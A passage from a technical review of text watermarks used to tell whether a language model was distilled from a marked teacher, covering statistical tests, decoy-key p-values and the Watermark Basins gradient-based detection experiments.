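where $\alpha$ is the ordinary threshold and $T$ the number of tokens. Zhao and colleagues tried this on 320 suspect models, half of them trained on marked answers about programming or maths, with windows of zero or one token. Using only general queries, LIDet classified 92.2% correctly, compared with 62.5% for random queries and a fixed threshold. Nearly all of the gain came from the threshold. Going back to a fixed one reduced accuracy to about 60%, while choosing queries at random cost only about two percentage points.

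The loss argument also works in reverse. If a copier later trains the student on unmarked text, the minimum of the loss moves back towards unmarked probabilities. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, 2,500 further training steps on ordinary web text removed all three kinds of mark they tried.

### Reasoning traces and verdicts in 2026

*TextSeal* tests distillation with the kind of marks that companies now prefer, which are distortion-free and use longer windows. A 14-billion-parameter teacher wrote step-by-step solutions to 5,000 maths problems, and a three-billion-parameter student, Qwen2.5-3B, trained on them. The experiment compared an unmarked control with plain Gumbel-max sampling, TextSeal's two-key scheme and SynthID-Text, all three using a three-token window.

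The researchers cleaned the data as a competent copier would. They kept only complete solutions with correct answers and little repetition, and dropped problems the student could already solve. This left 1,991 to 2,408 solutions for each method. Training on them raised the student's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 64.5% to between 75% and 80%.

All three marks transferred. The p-value for TextSeal was $2.1\times10^{-84}$ with all tokens weighted equally and $3.7\times10^{-110}$ with more weight on tokens that had more plausible alternatives. With equal amounts of training data, single-key Gumbel-max sampling left a stronger trace than TextSeal, as one would expect if a second key makes the pattern in the student's training data less distinct.

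But these p-values come from very favourable conditions. The test used the exact solutions the student had trained on, took the student's most likely token at each position, and scored between 1.4 and 2.2 million tokens. An owner without the copier's data or the student's parameters is in a position closer to that of Zhao and colleagues, who got a z-score of 1.15 with the same window length.

In another experiment, the mark failed to transfer. In *JudgeStealer*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) copied the ability of large language models to grade answers. They put a green-list mark on the outputs of one such judge, Qwen3-32B, and the marked outputs had an average z-score of 6.92, above the detection threshold of 4. Two students trained on the judge's verdicts, with about one and two billion parameters, scored −0.26 and −0.22.

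This is probably because the students received very little marked text. The attack mainly collects a numerical score for each answer, then builds comparisons and rankings from these scores without querying the teacher again. A score leaves little choice of wording, and the copier writes the rest of the training data. The attack is also designed to need few queries.

The test was not very sensitive. Sun and colleagues report average z-scores, which don't grow with the number of answers, whereas a single z-score for all the answers together would. Students of the unmarked judge scored −1.11 and −1.02, so the usual words of a verdict may have been mostly red under this key, which is the imbalance that LIDet corrects. Students of the marked judge scored about 0.8 higher. That difference could be a faint trace of the mark or chance, but it would not support an accusation of copying.

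### Choosing changes that a student will learn

All the text marks so far ignore how the student learns. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a second model to predict which changes a student would pick up. Despite the name, their method alters the teacher's answers, so it is a distributed watermark. The second model, or proxy, is a small language model that stands in for the unknown student. For each token, the system takes four steps:

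1. It computes the green list $S$ from the key and the last two tokens, as usual.
2. It runs the proxy on the text so far, which gives a probability $q_t$ for every token $t$. The sum over the green list, $L=\sum_{t\in S}q_t$, is the chance that the proxy would write a green token next.
3. It estimates for every token $t$ how much $L$ would rise if the proxy trained on $t$ in this context.
4. It adds this estimate, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$, to the teacher's score for the token and draws from the resulting probabilities.

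The third step needs some calculus. Training on $t$ moves the proxy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises $\log q_t$ fastest. For a small step, the change in $L$ is proportional to

$$\big\langle\nabla_\theta\log q_t,\ \nabla_\theta L\big\rangle.$$

This product is large if the parameter changes that make $t$ more likely also make green tokens in general more likely. Computing it separately for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. Xu and colleagues therefore assume that training can adjust each token's score independently of the others and about equally easily, which is exactly true if only the proxy's last layer trains. After dropping a term that is the same for all tokens, they get

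$$\Delta_t=q_t\,\big(\mathbb 1[t\in S]-L\big),$$

where $\mathbb 1[t\in S]$ is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one. Green tokens get a bonus and red ones a penalty, both in proportion to how likely the proxy thinks the token is.

Like a fixed bonus, the new method strongly favours green tokens when there is a real choice, but it mostly leaves the text alone when there is none. The earlier examples show this difference. Xu and colleagues treat $\lambda=64$ and $\delta=5$ as comparable because each leaves their teacher with about 80% accuracy on GSM8K. Suppose for simplicity that the proxy and teacher give the same probabilities. If "grey" (0.4) is green and "overcast" (0.6) is red, both methods choose "grey" at least 99% of the time. If "Obama" is red with a probability of 0.99 and a single green token has the remaining 0.01, the fixed bonus multiplies the green token's weight by 148,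 and the probability of "Obama" drops to 0.40. With the proxy's adjustment, it stays at about 0.97.

In the main experiments, the teacher had seven billion parameters and the proxy was Qwen2.5-3B. The student was either the same model as the proxy or Llama-3.2-3B, which is from a different family. The students trained on answers to either 7,473 maths problems from GSM8K or 8,192 conversation prompts. A third experiment used 674 programming tasks and related models specialised in code. To test a student, the owner used newly generated marked text for the same prompts, not the student's training data.

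In all three areas, the new method gave lower p-values than green lists when the teacher's answers were of equal quality. In one comparison on GSM8K at equal teacher accuracy, the p-value was 0.01 with the new method and 0.09 with green lists. The programming answers came from a teacher at temperature zero, so a text mark can reach a student through the most likely token alone.

Xu and colleagues also trained 100 students on each kind of marked answer and 100 on unmarked ones. In the hardest setting, with black-box access and a student from a different family than the proxy, they set the threshold so that it flagged none of the unmarked students. At that threshold, they detected 55% of the students trained on answers marked with the new method and 24% of those trained on answers marked with green lists. The marks were strong enough to reduce the teacher's accuracy considerably, to 67% with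 the new method and 66% with green lists.

The advantage also has limits. When the owner tested with the student's exact training text, the two methods did about equally well on programming tasks and, if the student differed from the proxy, on GSM8K. Both methods weakened as the share of marked training data fell, and neither worked well when the share was very small. The share could be small in practice, because Xu and colleagues expect an owner to mark only the answers to requests that look like copying, so that other customers don't lose quality. A copier who spreads the queries over many ordinary-looking accounts might then collect mostly unmarked answers.

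## How is a weak signal turned into a test with a known error rate?

A student may inherit a trace so faint that only 51% of its tokens are green, compared with 50% by chance. An independently trained model can also reach 51% by luck, especially if the owner looks at only a few hundred tokens. The owner must therefore calculate how often luck alone would produce a result at least as high as the one observed. Mistral gives the example of an ordinary coin, which matches a secret sequence of 12 tosses with a probability of $2^{-12}$, or about one in 4,000.

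### The null hypothesis

The calculation starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption of innocence that the owner tries to refute. Xu and colleagues define it as the suspect model's outputs being independent of the owner's key. A model can satisfy this and still closely resemble the teacher. It may have the same architecture and similar training data, or it may even have been trained on the teacher's unmarked answers.

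The hypothesis requires no assumptions about how the suspect writes, because the randomness comes from the key, which the owner chose at random. For example, "Obama" is very predictable after "Barack", but if green lists cover half of the vocabulary, it is green under only half of all possible keys. The p-value is the share of possible keys under which the same outputs would have scored at least as high.

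The tests for the early synonym watermarks assume that natural text uses each synonym at a fixed rate. If that rate is slightly wrong, a false alarm becomes more likely as the amount of text grows. Sander and colleagues ran the original code on unmarked answers and got a p-value of 0.76 for 10 lines of text, 0.16 for 100 lines, $2.2\times10^{-7}$ for 500 and $8.8\times10^{-13}$ for 1,000.

### From a count to a z-score

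Let each token count as 1 if it is green and 0 if it is red. Under the null hypothesis, this value has a mean of $\gamma$, the green share of the vocabulary, and a variance of $\gamma(1-\gamma)$. For $T$ independent tokens the means and variances add up, so the count has a mean of $\gamma T$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}$. Dividing the excess over the mean by this standard deviation gives the z-score of the green-list test. For large $T$ it follows a bell curve, and an innocent model reaches 3.09 with a probability of 0.001. (Sander and colleagues avoid the approximation by computing the binomial probability exactly.)

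If the suspect's true green share is $\gamma+d$, its expected z-score is

$$\mathbb E[z]=\frac{d\,\sqrt T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad T=\frac{z^2\,\gamma(1-\gamma)}{d^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.5$ and an excess of one percentage point, the expected score reaches 3.09 after about 24,000 tokens ($3.09^2\times0.25/0.01^2$). Halving the excess quadruples the number of tokens needed, to about 95,000.

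At these sample sizes, half of the copies would still score below the threshold, because their actual scores scatter around the expected one. To catch 90% of copies with a one-point excess, the owner needs an expected score of about 4.37, which takes 48,000 tokens. That would be only 480 answers of 100 tokens each if every token were independent, but many of the tokens a model writes are not. In their black-box tests, Sander and colleagues generated about 1.5 million tokens and could score 600,000 of them.

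For Gumbel-max sampling, the detector instead converts each token's keyed number $R$ into $-\ln(1-R)$. Under the null hypothesis, $R$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so this value exceeds $s$ with probability $e^{-s}$, and its mean and variance are both 1. The sum over $T$ independent tokens follows a gamma distribution with mean $T$, which *TextSeal* uses to calculate an exact false positive rate for any threshold.

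With two keys, TextSeal's detector averages the two scores for each token, weighted by how often the service uses each key. The averaged score still has mean 1, and its variance falls to $\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2$. This works better than computing a p-value for each key and correcting for the two tests. Mistral's detector, TextOrca, also weights the tokens by their probability and gives a conservative p-value without calibration on unmarked text. Both detectors are mainly for judging texts, but the same reasoning applies to a suspect model's output if the scored tokens are independent.

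### Hoeffding's bound

With open-weight access, the owner can read the suspect's total probability for green tokens in each context, say 0.57, instead of drawing one token. The data are then numbers between 0 and 1, and the binomial formula no longer applies because their variance depends on the suspect. Xu and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only that the $n$ values are independent, lie between 0 and 1, and have a mean of $\gamma$ under the null hypothesis. If their observed average is $g>\gamma$, a valid p-value is

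$$p=\exp\!\big(-2n(g-\gamma)^2\big).$$

The formula gives an upper bound on the probability of such a result, and the true probability is usually smaller. For $g=0.51$, $\gamma=0.5$ and 24,000 contexts, the bound is $e^{-4.8}=0.008$, eight times the value from the z-score. Lowering the bound to 0.001 takes about 34,500 contexts.

The extra queries give the owner a bound that holds at any sample size and does not assume a normal distribution. Xu and colleagues checked it on 100 student models trained on unmarked answers. At every threshold they set, the share of these models with a p-value below the threshold was no greater than the threshold itself.

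### Why repeated n-grams count once

Repeating a phrase adds no new evidence, because the key determines only once whether "nice" is green after "weather is". If the suspect writes "weather is nice" 500 times, the green count rises by either 500 or 0, depending on a single random draw.

Suppose every phrase in the sample occurs four times. The true standard deviation of the count is then twice what the formula assumes, so every z-score comes out twice as large as it should. About one innocent model in 44 has a correct z-score of 2 or more by luck. The owner would calculate a score of 2 as 4, which only about one innocent model in 30,000 should reach.

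The remedy is to count each repeated item only once. Sander and colleagues count each combination of window and next token once, so "nice" and "cold" can both count after "weather is". This is reasonable for tokens the suspect has written, because whether one word is on a random green list is almost independent of whether another is. Xu and colleagues use each window only once. This stricter rule matters when the owner reads probabilities instead of written tokens, since two readings after the same window would mostly cover the same likely words.

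Removing duplicates also limits how much evidence the owner can collect. With a window of length zero there is only one green list, so a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives at most 32,000 coin tosses. The words a model commonly uses give far fewer, however many queries the owner makes.

New combinations keep appearing in longer windows, but many carry no trace of the watermark and only add noise. In *Watermark Basins*, the detection rate of a token-counting test peaked within roughly the first half-million tokens and then declined.

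### Tokens copied from the prompt

Owners often prompt a suspect model with marked text from the teacher, because this recreates the contexts in which a student would have learned the mark. However, it can also cause a false positive. If the prompt contains the marked sentence "The weather is nice", almost any language model that later writes "The weather is" will tend to continue with "nice". The teacher used the key in choosing that word, so the suspect's output depends on the key through the prompt, whatever the suspect was trained on.

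Sander and colleagues measured this effect on a student trained only on unmarked answers, for which the average p-value should be about 0.5. Even though they counted each combination of window and token only once, the average was below $10^{-30}$ with black-box access and 0.053 with open-weight access.

They then added another rule, which skipped any token whose window had already appeared, either in the marked prompt (with black-box access) or anywhere earlier in the model's input (with open-weight access). The averages rose to 0.42 and 0.46.

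To save computation, Sander and colleagues ran these checks on one innocent student with different texts and watermark settings, not on many innocent models. The p-values stayed slightly below 0.5, which they suspect is because phrases that share shorter n-grams are not fully independent.

### Ranking the real key among decoys

The owner can avoid most of these assumptions by comparing the real key with decoy keys. The owner draws $M$ decoys $k_1,\dots,k_M$ in the same way as the real key $k^*$, and computes the same score $S$ for all of them from the suspect's outputs. *Watermark Basins* defines the p-value as

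$$p=\frac{1+\#\{j:\ S(k_j)\ge S(k^*)\}}{M+1}.$$

If the real key scores higher than all 999 decoys, $p=1/1000$. If four decoys score at least as high, $p=5/1000$.

Under the null hypothesis, the suspect's outputs contain no information about which of the 1,000 keys the owner used. The real key is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, and it ranks first with a probability of exactly 0.001 if there are no ties. Ties count against the owner, so they can only lower this probability. This reasoning doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed or that tokens are independent. If the suspect repeats itself, the spread of every key's score increases equally.

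This only works if the procedure treats all the keys alike. If the prompts contain text marked with the real key, tokens copied from them raise that key's score and no other, and adding decoys doesn't correct this. In *Watermark Basins*, the suspect gets the same prompts for every key, and the key only determines which of the teacher's answers serve as the reference.

The test uses only the real key's rank, so beating all 999 decoys gives a p-value of 0.001 whether the margin is small or large. The p-value can't be lower because the real key counts as one of the 1,000 keys. Reaching one in a million would take 999,999 decoys. That may be practical for a green-token count, since each decoy only requires recolouring text that the owner already has. In *Watermark Basins*, however, the teacher has to generate new answers under every key, which takes about 27 minutes per key on one graphics processor,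 or 450 hours for 1,000 keys.

The guarantee is also an average over keys, so an owner's single key can have a false positive rate well above the nominal one. *Watermark Basins* treated each of 1,000 keys in turn as the real one and tested it on the outputs of 43 clean models, each at three temperatures. At a nominal false positive rate of 5%, the median key flagged 4.3% of these outputs. One key in ten flagged 9.9% or more, and the worst flagged between 23% and 26%, depending on the length of the n-gram window.

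With 1,000 keys, some will do badly by chance, but the worst should rarely exceed 13.5% by chance alone. Part of the gap may come from testing each model three times, since the three results are related. Even so, an owner who plans to use one key for years should first test it on many clean models.

### How much the older experiments establish

The 2022 and 2023 papers on wave watermarks did not report p-values. CosWM, DRW and GINSEW all use the periodogram's signal-to-noise ratio, which is not a probability. An owner who measures a ratio of 16 cannot tell from that alone how many innocent models would score as high.

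The rankings by Charette and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, even when perfect, don't give the false positive rate at a given threshold. An owner with a single suspect model needs a threshold because there is nothing to rank the suspect against. Sander and colleagues raise the same objection to GINSEW, which has no statistical test for its score and relies on a threshold set by experience.

One can try to estimate the rate from the innocent models in the experiments, but there were few of them. If the true false positive rate is $r$, the chance that $n$ independent innocent models all pass is $(1-r)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $r$ for which this chance falls to 5%:

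$$r_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n.$$

| Innocent models without a false alarm | Example | Upper bound on the false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | DRW, each task | 13.9% |
| 30 | GINSEW, each task | 9.5% |
| 100 | Xu and colleagues | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | – | 0.1% |

Judging by the control group alone, the threshold at which Xu and colleagues flagged no innocent student could still have an actual false positive rate of 3%. Their Hoeffding p-values provide separate protection against false positives, which the wave watermarks lacked.

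The bound also assumes that the innocent models are representative of future suspects. A competitor's model may have been trained differently from the ones Zhao and colleagues used to test GINSEW, and may behave differently.

### A p-value for a periodogram peak

To turn a peak into a p-value, the owner needs to know how high the periodogram rises without a watermark. For Gaussian noise of known variance, the power at a frequency chosen in advance exceeds $x$ times its average with probability $e^{-x}$, so a ratio of 6.9 corresponds to $p=0.001$. Because the key fixes the frequency before the test, the owner doesn't have to correct for searching several frequencies. An owner who searched $N$ independent frequencies for the highest peak would have to use $1-(1-e^{-x})^N$ instead.

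The ratios of DRW's innocent models fit this formula surprisingly well. Across the eight settings reported by Zhao and colleagues, the highest ratio among the 20 innocent models averaged 3.6, which is also the average maximum of 20 random draws from the exponential distribution. If the formula also held at higher ratios, an innocent model would reach 16, about the lowest ratio of any copy, only once in nine million cases.

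DRW's evidence is therefore probably much stronger than the bound of 14% suggests. But 20 models are too few to check whether the formula still holds at one in nine million. It may not, because class probabilities are not Gaussian. Also, in DRW's sentence tasks, all sentences with the same second token share one position on the wave, so a quirk in how a model handles them is counted many times, like a repeated n-gram.

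Decoy keys can avoid this problem. For CosWM, the owner could keep the suspect's answers, the target class and the frequency fixed, and draw 999 random directions as decoys. The owner would then recompute the pictures' positions and the signal-to-noise ratio for each direction, and rank the secret direction's ratio among those of the decoys. This takes only arithmetic on stored answers and works for noise of any shape. The owner must not use the secret direction to select the test pictures, and should fix the cut-off for low-confidence answers before seeing any scores. Karim and colleagues' 2026 re-test compared the real key with 1,999 others, which allows p-values down to 0.0005.

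### Testing many suspects

A false positive rate of 0.1% sounds strict, but it applies to each test separately. If an owner audits 200 innocent suspects and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.999^{200}\approx0.18.$$

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable overall risk by the number of tests. To keep the overall risk at 5% for 200 suspects, the owner needs $p\le0.00025$ for each, which a rank test can reach only with at least 3,999 decoys. The correction remains valid if the results are related, as they may well be when the owner tests every suspect with the same unlucky key.

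The same problem can arise with a single suspect if the owner tries several topics, languages or detectors and reports only the best result. Sander and colleagues tested one student with Wikipedia prompts in five languages and got p-values from below $10^{-50}$ to about 0.008. An owner who picks the lowest of the five p-values has to multiply it by five.

Alternatively, Sander and colleagues suggest combining all the results with Fisher's method. Under the null hypothesis, the quantity

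$$X=-2\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln p_i$$

follows a chi-square distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom if the $m$ tests are independent. Two p-values of 0.03, neither convincing alone, combine to about 0.007. To keep the tests independent, the owner should not score the same n-gram in more than one of them.

Checking the p-value after every batch of queries and stopping as soon as it drops below 0.001 is another form of repeated testing. The tester should either fix the number of queries beforehand or use a threshold that allows for the repeated checks.

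### When the test finds nothing

A p-value above the threshold does not show that the suspect is innocent. Suppose a copy has an excess of half a percentage point and the owner scores 24,000 independent tokens. Its expected z-score is only 1.55, well below the 3.09 needed to flag it. The test would fail to flag about 94% of such copies and 99.9% of innocent models, so a negative result hardly helps to tell them apart.

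The choice of questions can matter more than their number. With a 1% threshold and a three-token window, the detector in *Watermark Basins* found 83% of students trained on maths answers when it used questions from the same maths collection, but only 4% when it used programming questions. A negative result therefore applies only to the subject area the owner tested.

An owner can make a negative result more informative by reporting an upper limit on the excess of green tokens. If exactly half of 24,000 independent tokens are green, the 95% upper limit on the excess is about 0.53 percentage points. To learn how large an excess real copies show, the owner can train some students and test them in the same way. If nearly all of them show an excess above the limit, the suspect is unlikely to be a copy of that kind. It could still be a student that saw fewer marked answers or had further training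 on clean data.

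## Can a distilled language model be identified from its text alone?

An owner usually has to try to identify a copy from its text alone, because a rival that sells a copied model as a service shows customers only its answers. Access to the weights would make identification much easier, because the owner could run the teacher's marked text through the suspect model and test it in contexts like those in which a copy learned the mark. With black-box access, the suspect model generates its own text, which soon leads to contexts that its marked training data never covered.

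Text alone also gives the owner less evidence per token. If a copy gives green tokens a total probability of 0.51 in some context instead of 0.50, an owner with open-weight access can see the 0.51. An owner with only the text sees whether the token is green or red, and the random error in that one observation is about 50 times as large as the 0.01 excess. Sander and colleagues compared the two kinds of access on a student with 10% marked training data, without using any record of the copier's queries. After 250,000 tokens, the p-value was about $10^{-12}$ with open-weight access and about 0.001 with black-box access.

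A copier who has only text to learn from may also pick up less of the watermark. *How To Catch a Distilled Model* (2026) describes a small experiment in which a teacher model makes 256 chosen tokens slightly more or less likely, in a pattern set by a key, whenever certain of its neurons fire. The test uses the suspect's token probabilities. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities passed the detection threshold. One trained on hard labels did not, scoring 2.3 standard deviations above the average for 1,000 random keys, or 1.8 after a correction for the unmarked teacher's tendencies. A black-box test of a language model is harder on both counts, because the student learned from text and the owner can see only its text, not its probabilities.

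### Counting tokens only where a copy could have learned the mark

A student can show the mark only after n-grams from its marked training text, so Sander and colleagues' black-box test starts with a list of such n-grams. If the owner has kept the answers sent to the presumed copier, the list contains every n-gram in those answers. Otherwise, the owner has the teacher write new marked text of the kind the copier probably collected, and lists the n-grams in that. Sander and colleagues used 100,000 new instructions with answers for this. The owner then prompts the suspect and scores a token in its answers only if the n-gram before it is on the list. The rules against repeated n-grams and against copying from the prompt still apply, and the owner compares the green count with chance as usual.

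The list helps most when the owner has the copier's actual answers. When 1% of a student's training data was marked, the p-value after 75,000 scored tokens was about $10^{-12}$ with the list and $10^{-8}$ without it. In another experiment, with 10% marked data and a list made from new text, the list only improved the average exponent of the p-value from −4.7 to −5.2.

The test is much more sensitive with records of the copier's queries. With complete records, it reached a p-value below $10^{-10}$ when 1% of the training data was watermarked. Without records, at least 10% of the data had to be watermarked for the p-value to fall below $10^{-5}$. Sander and colleagues consider the case without records the most realistic, since a copier can hide among other customers.

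A longer window makes the test much weaker. Sander and colleagues trained students entirely on marked text and scored 30,000 tokens from each. For green lists, the p-value was about $10^{-44}$ with a window of one token, $10^{-10}$ with two and 0.04 with four. For Gumbel-max sampling, the p-values for the same windows were about $10^{-47}$, $10^{-18}$ and 0.002. SynthID-Text's published window is four tokens, so an owner relying on this test would need far more text or a student whose text carried a stronger trace of the watermark.

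### A direction in the student's parameters

*Watermark Basins*, an October 2026 study from Meta, examines how marked training text changes a student's parameters, then tries to recover that change from the student's answers.

The researchers first worked with open-weight access. They trained the same base model twice on answers to the same maths problems, once with marked answers and once with unmarked ones. Each training run moves the parameters from their starting values $\theta_{\text{base}}$ to new ones. Let $\Delta_{\text{total}}$ be the change from marked training and $\Delta_{\text{task}}$ the change from unmarked training. Much of $\Delta_{\text{total}}$ simply comes from learning maths, so the researchers removed whatever part of it points along $\Delta_{\text{task}}$:

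$$c=\frac{\Delta_{\text{total}}\cdot\Delta_{\text{task}}}{\Delta_{\text{task}}\cdot\Delta_{\text{task}}},\qquad \Delta_{\text{wm}}=\Delta_{\text{total}}-c\,\Delta_{\text{task}}.$$

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and marked training changes them by $(3,1)$ while unmarked training changes them by $(2,0)$. Then $c$ is $6/4=1.5$, so the formula subtracts $(3,0)$ and leaves $(0,1)$, which is at right angles to the task direction.

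The researchers then shifted the marked student's parameters along each direction and repeated Sander and colleagues' open-weight test at every step. A small shift along $\Delta_{\text{wm}}$ made the mark undetectable, while much larger shifts along $\Delta_{\text{task}}$ left it detectable. They call the region where the mark stays detectable a watermark basin, which is long in the task direction and narrow in the direction specific to the key. If this holds generally, a copier can keep changing how the student does maths without losing the mark, and would need the key to find the direction that removes it.

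This map comes from one student and one key. The sharp loss of detection along $\Delta_{\text{wm}}$ shows that this remainder includes the watermark, but it must also include other differences, because marked and unmarked answers to the same problem differ in wording and sometimes in approach. Even two students trained on different sets of unmarked answers would differ somewhat.

### Turning text into a direction

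A black-box tester cannot compute $\Delta_{\text{wm}}$, but can examine how the suspect's text would change another model trained on it. The WM-Basin test in *Watermark Basins* uses a fixed small model as a probe for this.

The default probe is Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with three billion parameters. The owner adds an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that can be trained while the rest of the model stays fixed. After a short round of training on about 450 unmarked answers from the teacher, the owner freezes the adapter too. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, the owner then computes the gradient

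$$g(x,y)=\nabla_{\theta_{\text{probe}}}\log p_{\text{probe}}(y\mid x).$$

This is a list with one number for each adapter parameter. It gives the direction of change in the parameters that would make the probe more likely to write $y$ in reply to $x$. The owner doesn't change the parameters.

Suppose the key makes the teacher prefer "so" to "thus" after certain common phrases in maths solutions. The gradients of the teacher's answers include a slight push towards "so" in those places. If a student has learned the same preference, its own answers push the probe the same way. The push from one answer is tiny, but the owner averages over many answers. Every token contributes to this average, whereas the token-counting test uses only tokens whose windows are on its list.

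The owner needs one average gradient for the suspect and one for each key. For the suspect, the researchers used the first 512 tokens of each answer to 1,900 questions, about a million tokens in total. For the keys, the teacher answered 512 other questions from the same subject under the real key and under each of 999 decoy keys. A fixed random projection shortened all the gradients to 8,192 numbers while roughly preserving the angles between them.

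At this point every gradient points in much the same direction, because all the texts are maths solutions in similar English. The owner estimates these shared directions from models that never trained on marked text. The researchers used 43 public models, each at three sampling temperatures, and found the 100 directions in which the gradients of their answers varied most. With these directions as the columns of a matrix $U$, the owner removes them from a gradient $\Delta$ and compares what is left:

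$$\widetilde\Delta=(I-UU^{\top})\Delta,\qquad S(k)=\cos\big(\widetilde\Delta_{\text{suspect}},\widetilde\Delta_k\big).$$

The cosine is 1 if the two remainders point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Finally, the owner ranks the real key's score $S$ among the decoys' scores. This rank gives a valid p-value for the same reasons that apply to decoy keys in general.

Removing the shared directions makes the test much more reliable. Without this step, at a nominal false positive rate of 5%, one key in twenty flagged 38% or more of the outputs from clean models. Removing 100 directions lowered that figure to about 12% and raised detection of actual copies from 70% to 92% for a one-token window. Removing only a few directions improved neither, apparently because the strongest ones also contain some of the mark.

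The probe can belong to a different model family from the suspect. With a three-token window and a 0.1% false positive rate, Qwen probes detected 69% to 89% of one group of students, and Llama probes detected 67% to 72%. A SmolLM2 probe, which has a much smaller vocabulary, detected 34%. The short round of training matters more than the probe's family. The default probe detected 89% of the students after this training, 33% with an untrained random adapter, and 6% with no adapter.

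### Results for 1,200 students

The main experiment used one teacher, the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, marked with TextSeal's two-key scheme. The researchers chose 24 student models with 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters and trained up to 50 copies of each, for a total of 1,200 at each window length. Each student trained on 1,900 step-by-step maths solutions. The researchers ran Sander and colleagues' black-box test on the same million tokens per suspect. The table gives the share of students that each test detected.

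| n-gram window | False positive rate | Basin test | Token test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 86% | 52% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 79% | 29% |
| 2 | 1% | 78% | 29% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 66% | 12% |
| 3 | 1% | 65% | 7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 45% | 1.3% |

At the strictest setting, with a window of three, the basin test still finds nearly half of the students, while the token test finds almost none.

The gap is partly due to the version of the token test used. For 50 students of the TextSeal teacher, a version that gives more weight to tokens for which the teacher had a real choice raised detection at 0.1% from 28% to 60% with a one-token window and from 6% to 40% with a two-token window. The basin test's advantage at these short windows is therefore smaller than the main table suggests. With a three-token window, the weighted version's detection stayed at 2%, against 84% for the basin test.

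The basin test mostly missed students that had failed to learn maths. With a three-token window and a 0.1% false positive rate, it found 92% of the students based on Qwen3-8B-Instruct, which solved about 90% of GSM8K's school maths problems, but only 2% of those based on SmolLM2-135M-Instruct, which solved 2%. *Watermark Basins* concludes that a student can evade the test only by giving up the ability that made copying worthwhile. This conclusion is too strong even for these experiments, because the test found only 24% of the students based on Qwen3-8B-Base, which solved 87% of the problems.

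For students based on Google's Gemma models, the older test did better than the newer basin test when the window was short. With a one-token window, the older test detected 88% of the Gemma-2-2B students and the basin test detected 7%. These students solved only about 11% of the GSM8K problems, so they would be poor competitors, but the result shows that text can contain a mark even when the basin test doesn't detect it.

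All of the students were much smaller than leading commercial models. A student with hundreds of billions of parameters might show the mark more clearly, because it could learn the pattern from fewer examples, or less clearly, because training on 1,900 solutions might change the model less.

### Other marks and teachers

The basin test needs no formula for the particular watermark because it only compares text written under different keys. The researchers repeated the experiment with three other watermarks, training 50 students on each. With a three-token window and a 0.1% false positive rate, the basin test detected 100% of students for single-key Gumbel-max sampling, 78% for SynthID-Text and 34% for green lists with $\delta=2$. The token test detected 0% to 4%.

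The SynthID-Text result is the most relevant to current services, though it doesn't quite match any of them. The experiments used ten tournament rounds and windows of up to three tokens, while the published version uses a window of four. Anthropic says only that its version uses "a few words that come before". The experiments also didn't test switching among dozens of keys, which Mistral's design allows.

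Detection also depends on the teacher's style. With the usual three-token window and 0.1% false positive rate, the basin test detected 100% of students taught by Llama-3.1-8B, 91% of those taught by QwQ-32B and 30% of those taught by gpt-oss-120B. The token test detected 64%, 42% and 2%, respectively. The token test depends on repeated contexts, and students of Llama repeated 92% of their two-word contexts, compared with 65% for students of gpt-oss. These students trained for eight passes through the data instead of three, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for the main teacher.

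### Temperature and the copier's training recipe

A copier can often set the teacher's sampling temperature, and lowering it gives the watermark key less influence over which tokens are chosen. A temperature of 0.5, for example, squares the token probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, so a choice between 0.9 and 0.1 becomes one between 0.988 and 0.012. *TextSeal* includes a proof that the expected score of text marked by Gumbel-max sampling exceeds chance by at least an amount proportional to the text's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its word choices were. Lowering the temperature reduces the entropy and therefore this guaranteed minimum.

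*Watermark Basins* tested this with 100 students at each temperature, all based on Qwen2.5-3B. The keyed reference answers stayed at a temperature of 1.0, since an owner may not know which setting the copier used. Detection rates are given at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Teacher's temperature | Basin test, window 1 | Token test, window 1 | Basin test, window 3 | Token test, window 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
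| 1.0 | 100% | 26% | 88% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 2% | 62% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 2% | 22% | 0% |

Copiers who want reliable answers might well choose a low temperature without thinking about watermarks. This hardly helps them evade the basin test with a one-token window, but with a three-token window most of the students go undetected.

The share of marked data has an even stronger effect. The researchers fixed the training set at 1,900 solutions, the window at three tokens and the false positive rate at 1%. When at most 10% of the solutions carried the mark, the basin test did no better than chance. Once the share reached 75%, it detected more than 90% of students. The token test never detected more than 2% of them.

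This seems to contradict Sander and colleagues, who found a mark in the text of a student trained on 10% marked data. But their student trained on 100,000 short answers, and their watermark used a strong green-list bonus and a two-token window. In a separate open-weight experiment, they also found that the source of the unmarked data matters. With 10% of the data marked, the p-value was $10^{-32}$ when people wrote the other 90% and $10^{-15}$ when the same teacher wrote it without a mark. *Watermark Basins* filled the rest of its training sets with unmarked answers from the same teacher, which may make the mark harder to detect.

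Detection also depends on how much training can change the student. Like the probe, the students trained through an adapter, whose rank limits how many independent ways each layer can change. The basin test detected 16% of students with a rank of 16 and 100% with a rank of 512, the default in nearly all the experiments. A copier who chose a small adapter to save money would therefore be much harder to catch than the headline figures imply. Sander and colleagues saw a similar effect with open-weight access, where training a compressed model through an adapter gave a p-value of $10^{-11}$ and full training gave $10^{-32}$. The number of passes through the data mattered less, and 78% of students in *Watermark Basins* were still detectable after a single pass.

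### Asking about the right subject

All the students in the main experiment were trained and tested on maths. To find out how close the questions have to be to the training data, the researchers took 100 students trained on problems from the OpenR1-Math collection and tested them on five kinds of questions, rebuilding both tests for each kind. The rates below are for a one-token window and a 1% false positive rate.

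| Questions | Basin test | Token test |
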